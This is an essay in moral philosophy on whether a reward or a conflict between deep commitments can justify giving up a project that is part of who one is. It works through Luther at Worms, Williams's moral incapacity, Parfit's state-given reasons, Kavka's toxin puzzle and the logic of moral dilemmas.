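# Whether conflict between deep commitments, but not reward, can justify giving one up

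## The question and the terms it uses

In moral philosophy, a person has integrity if she keeps to the commitments that make her who she is. But people sometimes have good reason to give up causes, faiths and marriages, so a theory of integrity has to explain which reasons are good enough when the commitment is a deep one. Evidence that the cause was a mistake seems like a good reason, and money seems like the wrong kind of reason. It is harder to say whether a conflict between two equally deep commitments can justify giving one up.

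Martin Luther is a familiar example. In 1521 Emperor Charles V summoned him to the Diet of Worms, an assembly of the Holy Roman Empire. Luther expected to debate his theses, but the Diet wanted him to recant, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Here I stand, I can do no other*. He asked for a day to reflect, and on 18 April he answered that withdrawing the theses would violate his conscience. Historians have long thought it highly unlikely that he said "Here I stand, I can do no other", as Concordia Theology's *Martin Luther’s Stand at Worms, Uncut* (2021) reports. The historian Scott Hendrix, quoted in Christianity Today's *What Luther Said*, traces the words to the earliest printed version of the speech but allows that they could be genuine.

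Three things might have led Luther to give up his theses. Someone might have proved to him that the Catholic Church was right, including about indulgences. The Emperor might have offered him a fortune, or even the papacy, to change his convictions. Or his theses might have clashed with something else he held as deeply, for example if he counted his monastic vow of obedience as part of who he was and his superior ordered him to recant. (The proof and the fortune come from Etye Steinberg's *Integrity as Incentive-Insensitivity* (*Topoi*, 2024); the superior's order is invented.) Which of these could justify Luther, in his own eyes, in giving up his theses?

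In the Latin record from Worms, which the website Creature and Creator reproduces, Luther refuses to recant unless the testimony of scripture or evident reason convinces him. He mentions neither a reward nor a rival commitment in the passage.

### Projects and identities

In this report, a project is a lasting aim, cause, relationship or vocation that gives a person reasons to act. Raising a child, for example, gives a parent a reason to drive to karate class when she would rather nap.

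The word is common here because of Bernard Williams (1929–2003), a British philosopher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he spent much of his career asking how moral theory could avoid alienating people from their deepest values and life-projects. Williams called the deepest projects ground projects. He never set out the idea systematically, but Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, has collected the features of a ground project from several of his essays. It is closely tied to the person's existence, it gives his life meaning and so a reason to go on with it, and it may clash radically with morality. It need not be selfish, since some ground projects call for self-sacrifice and some consist in an attachment to one other person. The project of Williams's painter, who leaves his family in order to paint, plainly clashes with morality.

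The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard approached the question through the person rather than the pursuit. She introduced the term "practical identity" in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). *«Practical Identity» and Morality According to Korsgaard* explains that she meant a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking. Someone who values herself as a teacher finds an evening of marking essays worth the trouble, and would think less of herself if she sold the exam questions. Most people have several such identities (daughter, Catholic, citizen, friend), and acting on one can conflict with acting on another.

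Not all of a person's projects go this deep. Steinberg uses the term "self-identification" for when a person holds a project as part of who she is, so that it sets limits on her reasoning. Choosing a mille-feuille over an éclair hardly ever involves self-identification, but choosing to become a lawyer rather than a physician may. The term merges several notions that Williams kept apart, including integrity and personal identity. Steinberg says the paper builds on Williams and does not try to interpret him, so an objection to the paper is not necessarily an objection to Williams.

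### "I must" and "I cannot"

A person's deep projects show in what he finds he must do and what he finds he cannot do. Williams called the first a practical necessity and the second a moral incapacity. Roman Altshuler, in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013), illustrates practical necessity with a butler who is disposed to be honest. A constable asks him whether his master is at home, and the butler finds that he must say yes. He reaches this conclusion by deliberating, since his disposition did not settle the matter in advance. Not everyone disposed to be honest feels compelled to be honest about everything. Williams does not insist that the deliberation actually took place, only that the agent's dispositions could have supported it.

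The butler might also say that he cannot lie to the constable, which is the moral incapacity. Altshuler treats the two terms as positive and negative descriptions of essentially the same thing, but cautions that not every "cannot" that follows from a "must" is a moral incapacity. For example, if the butler must stay and answer, he cannot also be in the cellar, but no moral incapacity keeps him out of it.

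Moral incapacity is easy to confuse with phobia, disgust or ordinary weakness. It is typically the conclusion of deliberation, and the person who has it does not try to do the act. Altshuler's example of a merely psychological incapacity is his own inability to write a paper a month before the deadline. He would fail if he tried, and he plans around this as he would plan around not having a car. Moral incapacity covers only intentional acts, so a man who is morally incapable of defrauding his friend may still defraud him by signing the wrong letter. "Moral" is also meant very broadly here, and the painter may have moral incapacities that come from his painting. Steinberg's example is a pacifist chemist who cannot take a temporary job at a plant that makes nuclear weapons because of her commitment to pacifism, rather than any disgust at war.

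Williams also held that people discover their moral incapacities and do not choose them. He wrote, in a line that Altshuler quotes, that "nothing one can lose at will is an incapacity." So if Luther really cannot recant, he cannot respond to the Emperor's offer of a fortune by just deciding to be able to, and would have to do something to himself first.

### Reasons for an attitude and reasons for having it

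Proof is a different kind of reason from a fortune, as well as a more dignified one. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Derek Parfit (2001) drew the relevant distinction for desires. Object-given reasons for wanting something come from facts about the thing wanted, while state-given reasons come from facts about having the desire. Either kind can be intrinsic or instrumental, which makes four kinds in all. Parfit showed that a person may have all four for a single desire, using the example of wanting another person's suffering to end.

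| | Intrinsic | Instrumental |
|---|---|---|
| **Object-given** | The end of the suffering would be good in itself | The sufferer could enjoy life again |
| **State-given** | Wanting it to end may itself be good | The sufferer may take comfort from the sympathy |

The same distinction applies to reasons for belief. Evidence that a belief is true is an object-given reason for it, and a prize for holding the belief is a state-given reason. The classic example of a state-given reason is Pascal's wager. Let *p* be the probability that God exists, which can be as small as you like if it is above zero. If God rewards believers with infinite happiness, and belief has some finite value *c* (which may be negative) if there is no God, then the expected value of believing is *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is infinite. No finite disadvantage of believing can outweigh it. But nothing in this calculation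 makes God's existence more probable, so Gertken and Kiesewetter, in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, use the wager as an example of a candidate reason for belief that is not evidence.

A reward for holding a belief may not, strictly, be a reason for the belief. Gertken and Kiesewetter set out the argument with the example of a demon who threatens to torture you unless you admire him. You cannot admire him *for the reason that* he will otherwise torture you, but you can, for that reason, try to make yourself admire him, perhaps by visiting a hypnotist. If a reason for a response must be something people could act on in giving that response, then the threat is a reason to make yourself admire the demon, but not a reason to admire him. Persson, in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, likewise argues that some of what people ordinarily call reasons for an attitude are really reasons for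 wanting, intending or trying to have it. On this reading, which Steinberg adopts, a state-given reason is more accurately a reason to take steps towards an attitude, as Pascal's gambler would by attending services and reading scripture.

The distinction has critics. *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, for instance, rejects the orthodox view that it coincides with the distinction between the "right" and the "wrong" kind of reason. It argues that this view cannot account for certain reasons of the right kind against beliefs and intentions. One can accept that criticism and still use Parfit's two definitions.

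Another worry is that Parfit and Williams disagree about where reasons come from. Parfit thought that desires never provide reasons. Williams tied an agent's reasons to that agent's existing motivations, which puts him roughly with the theorists who base all practical reasons on the agent's desires or aims. On their theories, there are no intrinsic object-given reasons. So Steinberg is using Parfit's classification of reasons to develop an idea from Williams, who was closer to Parfit's opponents. This probably does little harm, because the question about Luther is what counts as a reason from his standpoint, and he plainly took facts about scripture and the Church to bear on his theses.

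### What the Emperor could buy

The Emperor's money could buy several things, the simplest of which would be Luther's signature on a recantation. If Luther signed but went on believing every one of his theses, he would have acted against his project without changing it.

He might instead reconsider, which means reopening the question of whether to keep the project, and he may end up keeping it unchanged. He had time for this during the day of reflection, though he could also have spent that day drafting his reply.

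Revising a project means abandoning it, demoting it below other things, or keeping it but no longer counting it as part of who one is. For example, if Luther had still thought his theses true but had come to regard them as just one of his academic opinions, he would have revised his self-identification but not his theology.

A person can also manipulate himself into a revision. People cannot change their convictions at will, so a Luther who wanted to lose his for money would have to work on himself. He could seek out the best papal theologians, read only their books, avoid his friends in Wittenberg, and try any method of suggestion available to him. If someone had instead shown him a proof that he accepted, he would have changed his mind about the theses by following the proof, with no need to manipulate himself. The clash with his vow is again harder to classify. He cannot ignore the conflict,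 but the fact that he cannot keep both commitments does not by itself show which of them is mistaken, if either is.

People can act against a commitment without reconsidering it. They drift out of friendships they never reconsidered, and under pressure they betray causes they still believe in. Williams thought that a person who is morally incapable of an action will not do it for a reward. Steinberg extends this incapacity to reconsidering a commitment. On this view, if two partners in a monogamous relationship begin to wonder whether to stay faithful, they are in a sense already no longer really committed, even if neither has done anything yet.

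### Justified in whose eyes

"Justified" here means justified from the agent's own point of view. Parfit gives the example of a man who falsely believes his hotel is on fire and jumps from it into the canal. The facts give him no reason to jump, but given what he believes, jumping may be perfectly rational. Likewise, if a clever forgery had convinced Luther that his theses were false, withdrawing them would have been justified from his point of view.

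The claim about rewards concerns only whether a payment could justify the change to the person who makes it, so it leaves open whether the project he gives up is any good. Altshuler, in criticising Williams, imagines someone committed to making others suffer for his own pleasure. Such a person might self-identify with his cruelty as firmly as Luther did with his theses. If a large enough payment got him to stop, everyone else would have reason to be glad, and some would think it worth the money, but the payment might still not justify the change *to him*. Being justified in one's own eyes also differs from feeling justified. A man who takes a bribe can usually find a reason that makes him feel justified, even though his other commitments may not support it.

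Steinberg argues that no reward can justify a person, from her own point of view, in reconsidering or revising a project with which she self-identifies, but that a conflict with another such project can. Two projects conflict in this sense when one requires an action that the other rules out.

Steinberg calls the resistance of deep commitments to reward incentive-insensitivity. Evidence can still justify a change, so Luther would lose none of his integrity if it led him back to Rome. In the paper's abstract, the rule covers every state-given reason, and the exception for conflict appears only in the body. The exception needs an argument because Steinberg classes conflict as a state-given reason too. Luther's inability to keep both his vow and his theses is a fact about his holding the two together. On its face, it has no more to do with whether indulgences are legitimate than a fortune from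 the Emperor would. Both are state-given reasons in Parfit's sense, yet only the conflict is supposed to be able to justify a change.

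## Commitment as resistance to reward

Williams wrote in *Moral Incapacity* (1993) that moral incapacities "are meant to be proof against rewards", in a passage that Steinberg takes as a starting point. Williams says that if a man accepts a large reward to do something everyone thought he was incapable of doing, the fact that he did it shows they were wrong about him.

The remark is about what people do. Steinberg extends it to reconsidering a commitment, and asks what could justify a person rather than what will move her. The shift to justification matters because people are weak. A pacifist who takes an arms dealer's money in a bad month may think, even as she signs the contract, that nothing justifies signing it. By Williams's test, her signing shows that she was never incapable of it. If the test is justification, she may be betraying her pacifism while still holding it as deeply as before.

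The extension rests largely on the example of the monogamous partners who begin to wonder whether to stay faithful, which is persuasive for some kinds of wondering. Suppose a company offers a woman a huge salary to move abroad and leave her husband for good. She lies awake until four, weighing the salary against the marriage, and then turns the job down. She has done nothing against the marriage, so Williams's remark gives no reason to doubt her commitment. But her husband might well be hurt to learn how close she came to accepting, and the extension explains why, since for that night she treated the marriage as something she might give up for money.

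Now suppose she lies awake asking the same question, whether to stay, because she has discovered that her husband has a second family. It would be odd to conclude that she was not committed. Steinberg can agree, because a terrible discovery about someone you love is an object-given reason, and such reasons can justify changing even a deep attachment. Steinberg also allows that the stability of a commitment need not be perfect. So the claim that committed partners cannot reconsider is too strong, and the defensible version is that they cannot reconsider in exchange for a reward. Many couples also have doubts that come from boredom or tiredness, with no particular reason behind them, and stay together for forty years. The example leaves open whether such doubts suspend a commitment, but the argument about rewards does not depend on the answer.

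### A commitment with a price

Steinberg's main argument is that a commitment with a price could not do what deep commitments do. In premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Holding a project as part of who you are sets limits to your reasoning, so that some actions are not options for you.
2. It can set those limits only if it also makes it irrational, in your own eyes, to reopen the question of whether to hold the project. Otherwise you could change your mind too easily, and the limits would disappear.
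3. If it does make this irrational, then the only state-given reason that can outweigh it is a contrary demand from another project that you hold in the same way.
4. A reward for giving up the project is a state-given reason, and it is not a demand of that sort.
5. So no reward can justify you in reopening the question, or in working on yourself to change the answer.

Premise 3 allows the exception for conflict, which needs its own defence. The case against rewards depends mostly on premise 2. Steinberg compares the property described in premise 2 to what philosophers call immodesty, where a method of forming beliefs recommends itself over its rivals. If a large enough reward could justify Luther in changing, he might as well have said, "If you don't make it worth my effort, I can do no other."

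Premise 2 looks most plausible when we consider the Emperor's options. Suppose no sum could justify Luther in recanting while he believes his theses, but 100,000 gulden could justify him in getting rid of the belief. Then the Emperor could pay him to spend a year with the papal theologians, after which Luther would recant without a bribe. Luther's resistance to being paid to recant would be worth very little if he didn't also resist being paid to change his mind. So anyone who accepts Williams's remark about acting has a reason to accept something like the extension as well.

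A commitment can still limit what someone does even if a large enough reward would justify giving it up. Let *R* be the smallest reward that would justify someone in trying to make herself drop a project. For an ordinary attitude, *R* is finite. For a deep commitment, the claim is that no such reward exists. But most people are never offered ten million pounds, so a chemist whose *R* is that high will behave, in any life she is likely to lead, just like a chemist who has no *R*. Both will throw away a job offer from a weapons plant without looking at the salary.

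Luther's refusal at Worms also had a condition, since he would have recanted if scripture or evident reason had convinced him. A condition therefore does not by itself make a commitment shallow, and Steinberg needs to say what is wrong with a price in particular. The most natural answer is that the two chemists reason differently about the same letter. The chemist with a price treats pacifism as one very weighty good among others and ignores small offers because she knows they would not outweigh it, while the other chemist does no weighing. If this is right, premise 2 is true of limits in a strict sense, but false in the looser sense in which a very heavy weight also limits what a person does. Steinberg seems to mean the strict sense. I do not think premise 2 alone can settle whether a person of integrity has to be like the chemist who does no weighing.

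### The wrong kind of reason

Most people would call a payment, however large, the wrong kind of reason for giving up a conviction. Sharadin (2015), in *Reasons Wrong and Right*, draws the same contrast for admiration. Someone's generosity is a reason to admire her, and so is her offer to pay you for admiring her, but only the generosity seems the right kind of reason. Philosophers call the task of explaining this difference the wrong kind of reasons problem.

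The problem is most pressing for theories on which being valuable consists in being a fitting object of a favourable attitude, such as desire or admiration. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) traces these theories to Franz Brentano in 1889 and discusses an objection from Roger Crisp. If a demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a saucer of mud, you have an excellent reason to prefer the mud, but the mud is still worthless. A defender of the theory has to explain why the demon's threat doesn't count. Parfit's distinction seems the obvious way to do this, because the threat is a fact about having the preference and doesn't make the mud itself any better.

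Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen conclude that the distinction does not help much. One difficulty is that a demon can make the reason a fact about the object. In a case of theirs, which Hieronymi (2005) recounts in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, a demon will punish you unless you admire him for his very determination to do so. That determination is a fact about him, the object of the admiration, but it still seems to be the wrong kind of reason. The Emperor could recast his offer in the same way, since it is, grammatically at least, a fact about the theses that he would pay Luther a fortune to abandon them.

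Hieronymi proposes that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. For some attitudes, settling a certain question amounts to having the attitude. If you settle for yourself that the butler did it, you thereby believe that he did. But suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly to his guilt, and you are a terrible liar. You may be convinced that it would be good to believe he did it and still not believe it, because you have settled only that the belief would be useful. Hieronymi calls evidence of the butler's guilt a constitutive reason for the belief, and the mob's threat an extrinsic one.

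This is why the Emperor's trick fails. His offer, however he words it, has no bearing on whether indulgences are legitimate, and Luther would have to settle questions like that to change his mind.

But the same explanation applies to shallow attitudes, so it cannot be what sets deep commitments apart. Nobody can come to believe that two and two are five just because they are offered a cheque, and nobody thinks this inability shows integrity. The indirect route, where people work on themselves to change an attitude, still needs explaining. Hieronymi points out that her distinction does not apply to ordinary actions, such as turning left or preparing dinner, because a reason in favour of such an action bears directly on whether to do it. Booking a hypnotist is an ordinary action, so a cheque is the right kind of reason for booking one, and it remains unclear why it could not be a good enough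 reason for Luther.

### Kavka's toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that separates the direct route from the indirect one. In Steinberg's version, someone offers you a large reward if tomorrow you intend to drink some bad medicine next week. You get the reward for the intention alone, whether or not you later drink the medicine.

The reward is for intending tomorrow to drink the medicine next week, so you would keep it even if you then poured the medicine down the sink. But to form that intention, you would have to settle that you are going to drink the medicine, and everything you know about next week counts against drinking it. You already know that nothing you do then will affect whether you get the reward, and that you will have no reason to drink. In Hieronymi's terms, the reward shows that the intention would be good to have, but does not bear on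 whether to drink.

It can be easy to form an intention because someone wants you to have it. Hieronymi imagines a researcher with a reliable intention detector who asks her to intend to drink a glass of water. She can form the intention by deciding to drink the water, and then drink it, since it does her no harm. The medicine, however, is unpleasant enough that you would not drink it without some further reason, and the reward does not give you one.

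Steinberg suggests that you could condition yourself to like the smell of the medicine, which might make it easy to intend to drink it. You may well end up drinking it, but this is sensible if the reward outweighs the conditioning and a dose of bad medicine. Steinberg thinks it could likewise be rational to have a hypnotherapist remove your belief that two and two are four, if somebody paid you enough.

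The bargain would not be sensible for Luther. When you weigh the reward against the medicine, you do so from a point of view that the conditioning doesn't change, since you care about the same people before and after and want the money for the same things. If Luther pays a hypnotist to remove his convictions, he may also think afterward that the deal was a good one, but only because he has lost the convictions that would have made him think otherwise. He has to decide before the treatment, when he still judges offers partly by his theses, and by that standard accepting the treatment would mean arranging to betray them.

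A shorter argument gives the same result. Reading only papal theologians in order to lose your faith is already an intentional act against the faith. So if Luther is incapable of acting against his theses for a reward, he is incapable of starting this reading for one, and the argument doesn't need a separate incapacity to reconsider. It works better for self-manipulation than for thought, since Luther could ask whether the fortune would be worth it without yet doing anything to his faith. It also assumes that losing the commitment would go against the project, which an unusual offer could make false.

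Whether an attitude is a commitment depends on its role in a person's life, not on its subject matter. A mathematician who counts honest work with numbers as part of who she is would be in Luther's position if someone offered to pay her to believe that two and two are five.

### The weaker resistance of plans

Ordinary plans also resist reconsideration, but for a different reason. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that plans help people with limited time and attention by narrowing what they have to think about. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes a theory that Bratman and two colleagues developed for artificial planners. In this theory, an agent with a plan ignores incompatible options by default and considers them only if something overrides that default.

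Suppose you have bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical. You do not compare the trip every morning with everything else you could do that weekend. But if one of your favourite artists announces a show in Washington for the same dates, you may reconsider, though you may still decide to go to New York.

Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider a plan whenever an incompatible prospect is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. Money is very easy to assess. An offer of ten thousand dollars to skip the musical would pass this test, and someone who refused even to think about it would seem rigid rather than principled. So a reward is a clear example of something that should make an agent reconsider a plan, but it is not supposed to justify giving up a deep commitment.

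The resistance of plans to reconsideration also depends on thinking taking time and effort. Cariani notes that an agent with effectively unlimited computing power would not need a separate filter, because it could deliberate from scratch every time. But Luther's resistance to the Emperor would presumably have been no weaker if he could have thought a thousand times faster. Bratman's theory explains why people leave most questions closed most of the time, but a commitment that someone would not reconsider for any reward needs another explanation.

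### Rival accounts of identification

Steinberg also offers incentive-insensitivity as an answer to the older question of what makes a desire or commitment a person's own rather than something that merely happens in her. Philosophers call this the question of identification.

On Harry Frankfurt's hierarchical account, a person identifies with a desire by taking a favourable higher-order attitude towards it. A gambler identifies with his desire to bet if he is glad to be moved by it, but not if he wishes he were rid of it. Watson and others objected that this leads to a regress. The gambler's wish is only one more attitude, and if it needs the support of a still higher attitude to count as his own, then that attitude needs support too, and so on.

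Steinberg's account requires no higher attitude. A project is part of who the gambler is if no reward could justify him in reconsidering it, whether or not he identifies with this fact about himself. That stops the regress, but it may introduce a circle. The justification has to hold from the person's own point of view, which Steinberg suggests understanding as the set of non-conflicting projects with which the person self-identifies. So to find out whether Luther's theses belong to the set, you have to ask whether the set could justify him in reconsidering them for a reward.

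Suppose Luther cares both about his theses and about getting rich. If his point of view consists of the theses, no fortune can justify dropping them, so they belong to it. If it consists of getting rich, a fortune does justify dropping them, so they do not belong to it. Both answers are consistent, so the definition does not determine which is right. Presumably that depends on how Luther actually reasons, but then facts about his reasoning play the role that Frankfurt gave to higher-order attitudes, and a full account would have to describe those facts.

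Frankfurt also anticipated part of the extension of Williams. According to Steinberg's summary, he held that a person may be unwilling to do something and also unwilling to change that unwillingness. But Frankfurt was describing the person's will, while incentive-insensitivity concerns what could justify her in giving up a commitment.

Gary Watson and Charles Taylor located the self in a person's values instead. Watson later recognised that people sometimes value acting in a way that they do not judge best, all things considered. Steinberg calls this the problem of "perverse" cases. A man might wholeheartedly humiliate a rival at dinner while knowing that he ought not to. On Steinberg's view, the man's valuing of the humiliation lies outside his self if a reward could justify him in getting rid of it.

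This gives a definite answer, but in some cases that answer seems irrelevant. Suppose the man would gladly accept £10,000 to be cured. He was still cruel at dinner, and his rival could reasonably blame him, rather than some alien impulse.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's integrationist account ties the self to deep, well-integrated attitudes. As Steinberg summarizes it, such an attitude moves a person to act, and she is not displeased that it does. Steinberg's "right price" objection is that a reward can please people. A big enough fortune might please Luther so much that, in his own view, it would make up for converting to Catholicism.

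An integrationist could accept this and deny that it is a problem. Luther's defiance at Worms could have been entirely his own even if a larger offer would have ended it, just as a house can be yours even if you would sell it for enough money. The objection succeeds only if an attitude must withstand any reward to be a person's own, which is the point in dispute. Incentive-insensitivity may be a better account of one especially deep kind of commitment than of everything that is a person's own.

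### Whether the thesis is true by definition

Steinberg says that self-identification excludes justification by reward "by definition". If Luther accepted the Emperor's fortune, this would show that we were wrong to think he self-identified with his convictions in the relevant way. The same goes for a pacifist who takes a job with an arms dealer for the high salary. An opponent can fairly object that this rules out any counterexample, since refusing the money confirms the thesis, while taking it only shows that the person was never committed.

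The best reply is that a definition can still be useful. A bulletproof vest is by definition one that bullets don't go through, but it takes tests to find out whether anyone makes such vests. Similarly, it may be true by definition that self-identification has no price, but it is a substantive claim that some people have commitments of this kind. It is another substantive claim that only such commitments can set strict limits to reasoning, and the argument about Luther's price is an argument for that claim.

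One problem with this reply is that people may have far fewer deep commitments than they suppose, because hardly anyone has had to refuse a fortune. Cox (2023) offers a partial answer in *Knowledge of Moral Incapacity*, arguing that moral incapacities come from reason itself, and that a person's reflective commitments help to explain both the incapacities and her knowledge of them. If so, a pacifist might know by reflecting on her commitments that she cannot build weapons, without first being offered a reward to do it. But people can reflect sincerely and still be wrong about themselves.

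A more serious problem concerns people who sell out. A woman might refuse military work for thirty years, go to prison for it, and then at sixty take a job with an arms dealer because he pays well. It is hard to believe that she was never really a pacifist. She seems to have been one and sold out, which she could have done only if she once had the commitment.

The thesis about justification can allow for this. The woman may have held her pacifism as part of who she was and then given it up for money without being justified, even in her own eyes. Steinberg describes acting against one's deepest projects as a form of self-betrayal, and only someone who has such projects can betray them. Allowing for it means giving up the inference, which comes from Williams, that anyone who takes the money was never committed. Taking the money would then be evidence about her commitment, and an observer would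 also want to know whether she thought the salary justified the change. If she sincerely thought it did, pacifism was no longer part of who she was by then, but this does not cast doubt on her commitment over the previous thirty years.

### A new commitment for a kidney

The rule against rewards applies only to commitments a person already has. Steinberg thinks it can be fine to take on a new one for a reward, and gives an example that draws on Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen. A patient needs a kidney, and a matching donor will give him one only if he truly cares about the donor's daughter.

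The donor wants the patient to see the girl as worthy of his care, so caring *for* her would not be enough. A nurse can care for his mother's killer without caring about him, and a father in prison can care about a child he is unable to look after. The kidney does not make the girl any worthier of care, so it is a state-given reason to care about her. Steinberg still thinks it would probably justify the patient in getting himself to care about her, and even in making this part of who he is.

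A reward of one kidney can justify the patient in taking on the commitment, but once he has it, no reward could justify him in giving it up. Steinberg defends this asymmetry by arguing that people acquire their projects in many ways. Some are born into a religious sect, and others choose a career in law or professional tennis. On his view, integrity depends on what people do with their projects once they have them.

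Promises have a similar asymmetry. If you promise a neighbour to water her garden for £20, and someone offers you £30 to let it die, you are still bound by the promise. But you owe a promise to another person, who can hold you to it, whereas the patient's commitment is supposed to bind him in his own eyes.

The toxin puzzle suggests a better defence. Once the patient has his kidney, it no longer gives him any reason to care about the girl, just as the reward in the puzzle gives you no reason to drink the medicine next week. If his caring depended on the kidney, he would stop when he left the hospital, and the donor would never have got what he asked for. So the patient has to care about the girl for her own sake. Once he does, he has, as he sees it, object-given reasons to care about her, and an offer of money to stop doesn't affect those reasons. Before he took on the commitment, he had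 no such reasons, and nothing in his point of view made the bargain a betrayal.

The asymmetry therefore seems defensible, but it leaves a loophole. Steinberg closes part of it by ruling out any new commitment that the patient could take up only by revising an old one, because he would then be revising the old one for a reward. But people cannot always foresee a conflict. Suppose the Emperor pays Luther a fortune to come to love an orphaned prince as his own son, and nothing in Luther's theses conflicts with this. Years later, Luther learns that he can keep the boy only if he swears obedience to the Pope. Paying Luther to give up his theses would not have justified his doing so. But if a conflict between two deep commitments can justify giving one up, the Emperor may have found a way to justify it indirectly, by paying Luther to take on the second commitment.

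## When two projects conflict

If a conflict between projects can justify giving one up but a fortune cannot, we need to know what counts as a conflict. Steinberg defines two projects X and Y as conflicting if and only if there is some action A that X makes a practical necessity and Y makes a moral incapacity. A person who holds both projects as part of who she is then has to do something she cannot do.

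Luther's vow and his theses would fit this definition. If his superior ordered him to recant, he must do so because of his vow but cannot because of his theses. Until that order came, he could have remained an obedient monk with unwelcome opinions about indulgences for years without the two projects conflicting.

### More than a shortage of time

Most of what people call a conflict between career and family falls short of this. In *On How Practical Identities Form a Successful Guide for Practical Deliberation*, van Gils (2019) describes a parent whose colleagues arrange an outing on the evening of her child's school performance. She hopes for a tenure-track post, and the outing is a good chance to show her involvement in the department, so she feels torn. She has a good reason to attend each event, but neither is a must. People get tenure without going on outings, and few parents would find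 it unthinkable to miss one school performance.

Shortages of money are similar. If a woman's savings will pay for either a year off to finish her novel or her son's tuition, she can rank the two, split the money or borrow. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) similarly argues that someone who has to choose among equally needy people, and cannot help them all, does not face a genuine moral dilemma if none of them has a particular claim on his help, because failing to confer a benefit is not always wrong. A shortage leaves something good undone, whereas a person in one of Steinberg's conflicts cannot avoid acting against something that makes her who she is.

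Career and family can conflict in this stricter sense, but only in a disaster. A ship's captain, for example, might have to stay aboard until the passengers are off while his daughter is drowning a hundred yards away. His two projects seem to call for two different actions, staying and swimming, but the definition concerns only one. To apply it, we have to infer "he cannot stay" from "he must swim to her". That inference is not always sound, as the example of the butler and the cellar showed. It is sound here because the captain would see staying aboard as leaving his daughter to drown, which he cannot intentionally do.

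The definition also depends on how we count projects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses a case from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. If her devotion to her children is a single project, she has no conflict between projects, which is hard to believe. It seems better to count her devotion to each child as a separate project. Then her devotion to one child makes choosing that child necessary, and her devotion to the other makes the same choice impossible.

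### Deriving a contradiction

Philosophers have argued about a more formal version of this predicament, called a moral dilemma. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would not allow genuine dilemmas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers began to challenge this assumption only in the last sixty years or so. McConnell (1978) described the challenge as recent in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*.

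Let O(A) mean that the agent ought, all things considered, to do A, and let C(A) mean that she can do A. O(A) and O(¬A) do not by themselves contradict each other, because the negation of O(A) is ¬O(A), the claim that it is not the case that she ought to do A. To derive a contradiction, we need two further principles. One is agglomeration, on which someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. The other is that "ought" implies "can", so that O(A) implies C(A).

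1. O(A). *One project requires A.*
2. O(¬A). *Another project requires her not to do A.*
3. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B), for any A and B. *Agglomeration.*
4. If O(A), then C(A), for any A. *"Ought" implies "can".*
5. O(A and ¬A). *From 1, 2 and 3, taking ¬A as B.*
6. C(A and ¬A). *From 4 and 5.*
7. ¬C(A and ¬A). *Nobody can both do something and not do it.*

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the first four lines is false. The same reasoning applies to two different actions that the agent cannot combine, such as staying on the ship and swimming. In that version, line 7 is a fact about the circumstances rather than a truth of logic.

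People who do not believe in moral dilemmas use the derivation to reject line 1 or line 2. Fives (2024) explains how this works for Agamemnon, the Greek commander who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Williams criticised a modern outlook that he called the morality system. According to this outlook, Agamemnon cannot have been obliged both to sacrifice her and not to sacrifice her, so one of the two obligations was only apparent.

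A shorter argument that Steinberg's definition leads to a contradiction, one that doesn't need agglomeration, fails because it uses "can" in two senses. The argument is that if one project makes A something Luther must do, and another makes it something he cannot do, "must implies can" is enough to produce a contradiction. But "ought implies can" concerns what is within a person's power, and a moral incapacity does not take anything out of his power. Luther, for example, was able to say the words of a recantation.

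### The premise that Williams gives up

Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has to reject agglomeration or "ought implies can". Some early defenders of dilemmas, including E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, rejected "ought implies can". Williams rejected agglomeration in "Ethical Consistency" (1965).

Williams begins by comparing moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Discovering that two of your beliefs cannot both be true tends to weaken at least one of them, but if you discover that you cannot satisfy two of your desires, you may go on wanting both things as much as before. He thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires, because someone who acts on one "ought" may still think that the other applied to her, and regret what she did not do.

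Suppose you separately promise two friends that you will help them move house, and both moves turn out to be on the same Saturday in different cities. You ought to keep each promise, but you never promised to be in two cities at once, and it is unclear what else could make it true that you ought to be. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* connects Williams's tolerance of such conflict to his view that a person's reasons depend on her motivations. Since motivations can conflict, a person can have reasons for each of two incompatible actions, and no theory can eliminate either reason.

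In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen defends Williams's account of moral conflict but finds this solution too crude, because it rejects every application of agglomeration. If you ought to feed the cat and ought to post a letter, you presumably ought to do both, but a logic without agglomeration cannot derive that. Beirlaen keeps the principle but makes it conditional on "ought implies can", so we can combine these two obligations while still blocking line 5.

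Neither solution is enough for conflicts of Steinberg's kind, if we read their oughts as all-things-considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out an argument that does not use agglomeration. It relies on the principle that no action is both obligatory and forbidden (if O(A), then ¬O(¬A)). Two oughts about different actions contradict this principle only if we also assume that when an action is obligatory, so is anything it brings about. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reject that assumption. But lines 1 and 2 are about a single action, so they contradict the principle directly. Lemmon thought that without the principle, deontic logic, the logic of obligation, would have nothing left but truisms and paradoxes.

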